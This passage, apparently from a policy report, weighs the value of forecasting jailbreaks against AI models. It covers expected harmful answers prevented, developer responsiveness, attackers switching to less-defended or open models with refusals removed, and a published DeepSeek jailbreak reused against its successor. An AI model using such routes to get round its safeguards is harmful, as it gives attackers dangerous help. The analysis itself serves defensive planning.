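A warning is most useful to a developer who intends to repair the weakness and needs a long time to do it. In the earlier example, attackers obtain 40 harmful answers a day. If the developer would have repaired the weakness within 14 days anyway, a warning can prevent at most 560 answers. If there is a 50% chance that the developer acts on the warning, and the repair stops 80% of attempts, the expected benefit is 560 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 224 answers prevented. If the repair takes a year to build, attackers would obtain 14,600 answers without a warning, and the expected benefit rises to 5,840.

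That larger benefit requires a year's notice. With one month's notice, the developer finishes the repair only a month sooner, and the expected benefit falls to about 480 answers. The most specific forecasts since 2023 gave at most three months' notice, so their benefit would have been much smaller than in the example.

Even an accurate forecast has no benefit if the developer does not act on it. The developer's willingness to act can therefore matter more than the forecast's accuracy. Raising the chance of action from 10% to 50% multiplies the expected benefit by five, while improving the accuracy of a forecast that is already right half the time can at most double it.

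A repair by one developer also helps less if attackers can switch to another model. Timm and colleagues warn that someone refused by one model may try others until one complies. In July 2026, that person could have avoided the two well-defended models and used either of two others. A warning that reaches only the most careful developers may mainly push attackers to other models, although it still matters when those developers have the most capable models.

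That lead does not last long. AISI cites estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. On one coding test, Moonshot reports 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so the gap may already be smaller for some tasks. Once an open model has the same dangerous ability, repairing the closed model no longer keeps that ability from attackers. AISI argues that the delay still gives governments and companies time to prepare. A hospital, for example, could fix its software before cheap tools for attacking it are widely available.

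For open models, predicting one more jailbreak adds little, since the developer should already expect people to remove the refusals. Forecasting the model's abilities is more useful, because the developer can still change the training data or keep the weights private. Changing the data can still leave much of an ability in place, as Moonshot's modest cut in hacking ability shows. AISI has seen early evidence that removing harmful data can prevent dangerous abilities while keeping harmless ones, but finds it unclear how precisely this works in practice.

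Developers could also make better use of what they already know. FAR.AI's team needed about 15 minutes to run the jailbreak published for DeepSeek-V3.2 against that model's successor. A developer that skips this check before release, or does not act on the result, is unlikely to prepare for attacks that nobody has carried out yet.
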